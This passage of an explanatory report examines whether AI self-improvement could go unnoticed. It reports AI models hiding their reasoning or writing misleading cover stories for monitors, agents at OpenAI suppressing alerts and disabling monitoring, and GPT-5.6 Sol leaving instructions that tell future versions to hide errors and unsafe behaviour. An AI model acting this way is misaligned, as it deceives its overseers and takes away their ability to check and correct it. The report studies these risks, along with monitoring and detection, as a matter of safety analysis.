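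The comparison probably makes developers look better at detecting self-improvement than they are, because the attack's victim had its own security team. A model that used its developers' computers to improve itself would give no outsider a reason to complain. But OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring, and developers routinely measure their models' abilities, so they are more likely to notice a large gain in ability than an unusual connection to another company's server.

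### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models work through a problem in a text called a chain of thought before answering or acting. Developers can search this text for signs of cheating or other unwanted behaviour. After the July attack, OpenAI said it was examining its agents' chains of thought, tool use and actions much more closely.

Reading a chain of thought is much easier than interpreting billions of weights, but it works only if the model writes down the reasoning that leads to its behaviour. Mills reports that more advanced models can reach complex conclusions while showing less of their work. Her sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely, or written a misleading "cover story" for the people and programs monitoring them. She gives no figures for how often this happened, so it could have been rare or common.

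OpenAI has published some evidence of the same difficulty. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also notes that OpenAI published research a month later which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Better monitoring of the chain of thought would not help if an agent could switch off the monitor. But OpenAI discovered what these agents had done, so their success was at most temporary.

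The closest of these cases to hidden self-improvement involved GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by UA.News, the model began leaving instructions for its future versions during training, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI noticed the instructions and published its findings.

The instructions did not make any later model more capable, so this was not self-improvement, but they suggest how hidden self-improvement might begin. If a model left its successors useful research methods instead of advice about hiding mistakes, and those methods reached later training unnoticed, each version could inherit gains that its developers had not made. Researchers have already shown that a related model can pick up skills from training data that would look ordinary to a reader. Nobody would need to design such a channel, but it would have to carry something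 valuable to matter, and the instructions from GPT-5.6 Sol fall well short of that.

Apollo's assignment at OpenAI addresses part of this problem. Its staff will look for attempts by models to weaken the controls on future versions, and will assess whether the reasoning behind those attempts would be detectable. They will be able to question versions of a model saved at different stages of training, which could show when a behavior first appeared. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they detect a test, so evidence from ordinary internal use will be especially valuable.

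### Would hidden self-improvement come to light?

None of these incidents involved a model that made itself more capable without its developers' knowledge. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the public would be to learn of such a case. Someone at the laboratory would have to detect it, and then the laboratory would have to publish it or an employee would have to leak it.

Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that such a case has occurred at 10%. If developers would detect half of all cases and half of those would become public, then seeing no public cases should lower the observer's estimate only to 7.7%. If the detection and publication rates were both 90%, the estimate would fall to about 2%. Publication would not matter to an insider who could see every laboratory's private records. With a 50% chance of detection, finding nothing in those records would lower the insider's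 estimate from 10% to 5.3%.

Large gains are much easier to detect than small ones. A model that suddenly doubled its ability would stand out in the tests developers run on each new version, but a small contribution could go unnoticed among the many other causes of progress. If a model had secretly added a tenth to the pace METR measured at Anthropic, METR's estimate would have risen by less than 0.2, well within its margin of uncertainty.

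Small hidden gains would matter mainly if they accumulated. If they did, developers who kept careful records of their research could notice that their models were improving faster than the research explained. But when AI systems do much of that research, a gain from a model's own idea may look like any other successful experiment.

It is also uncertain whether a developer would publish a case. OpenAI published its findings about GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions, though they were embarrassing and outsiders could hardly have discovered them. It also released a long report on the July attack, after Hugging Face had made the attack public. But Bonta's office says the company has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 or more incidents, and Transluce cannot publish what it learns about internal-only models. The absence of a public case should therefore reassure an outsider less than a developer,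 particularly about models that the laboratories never release.
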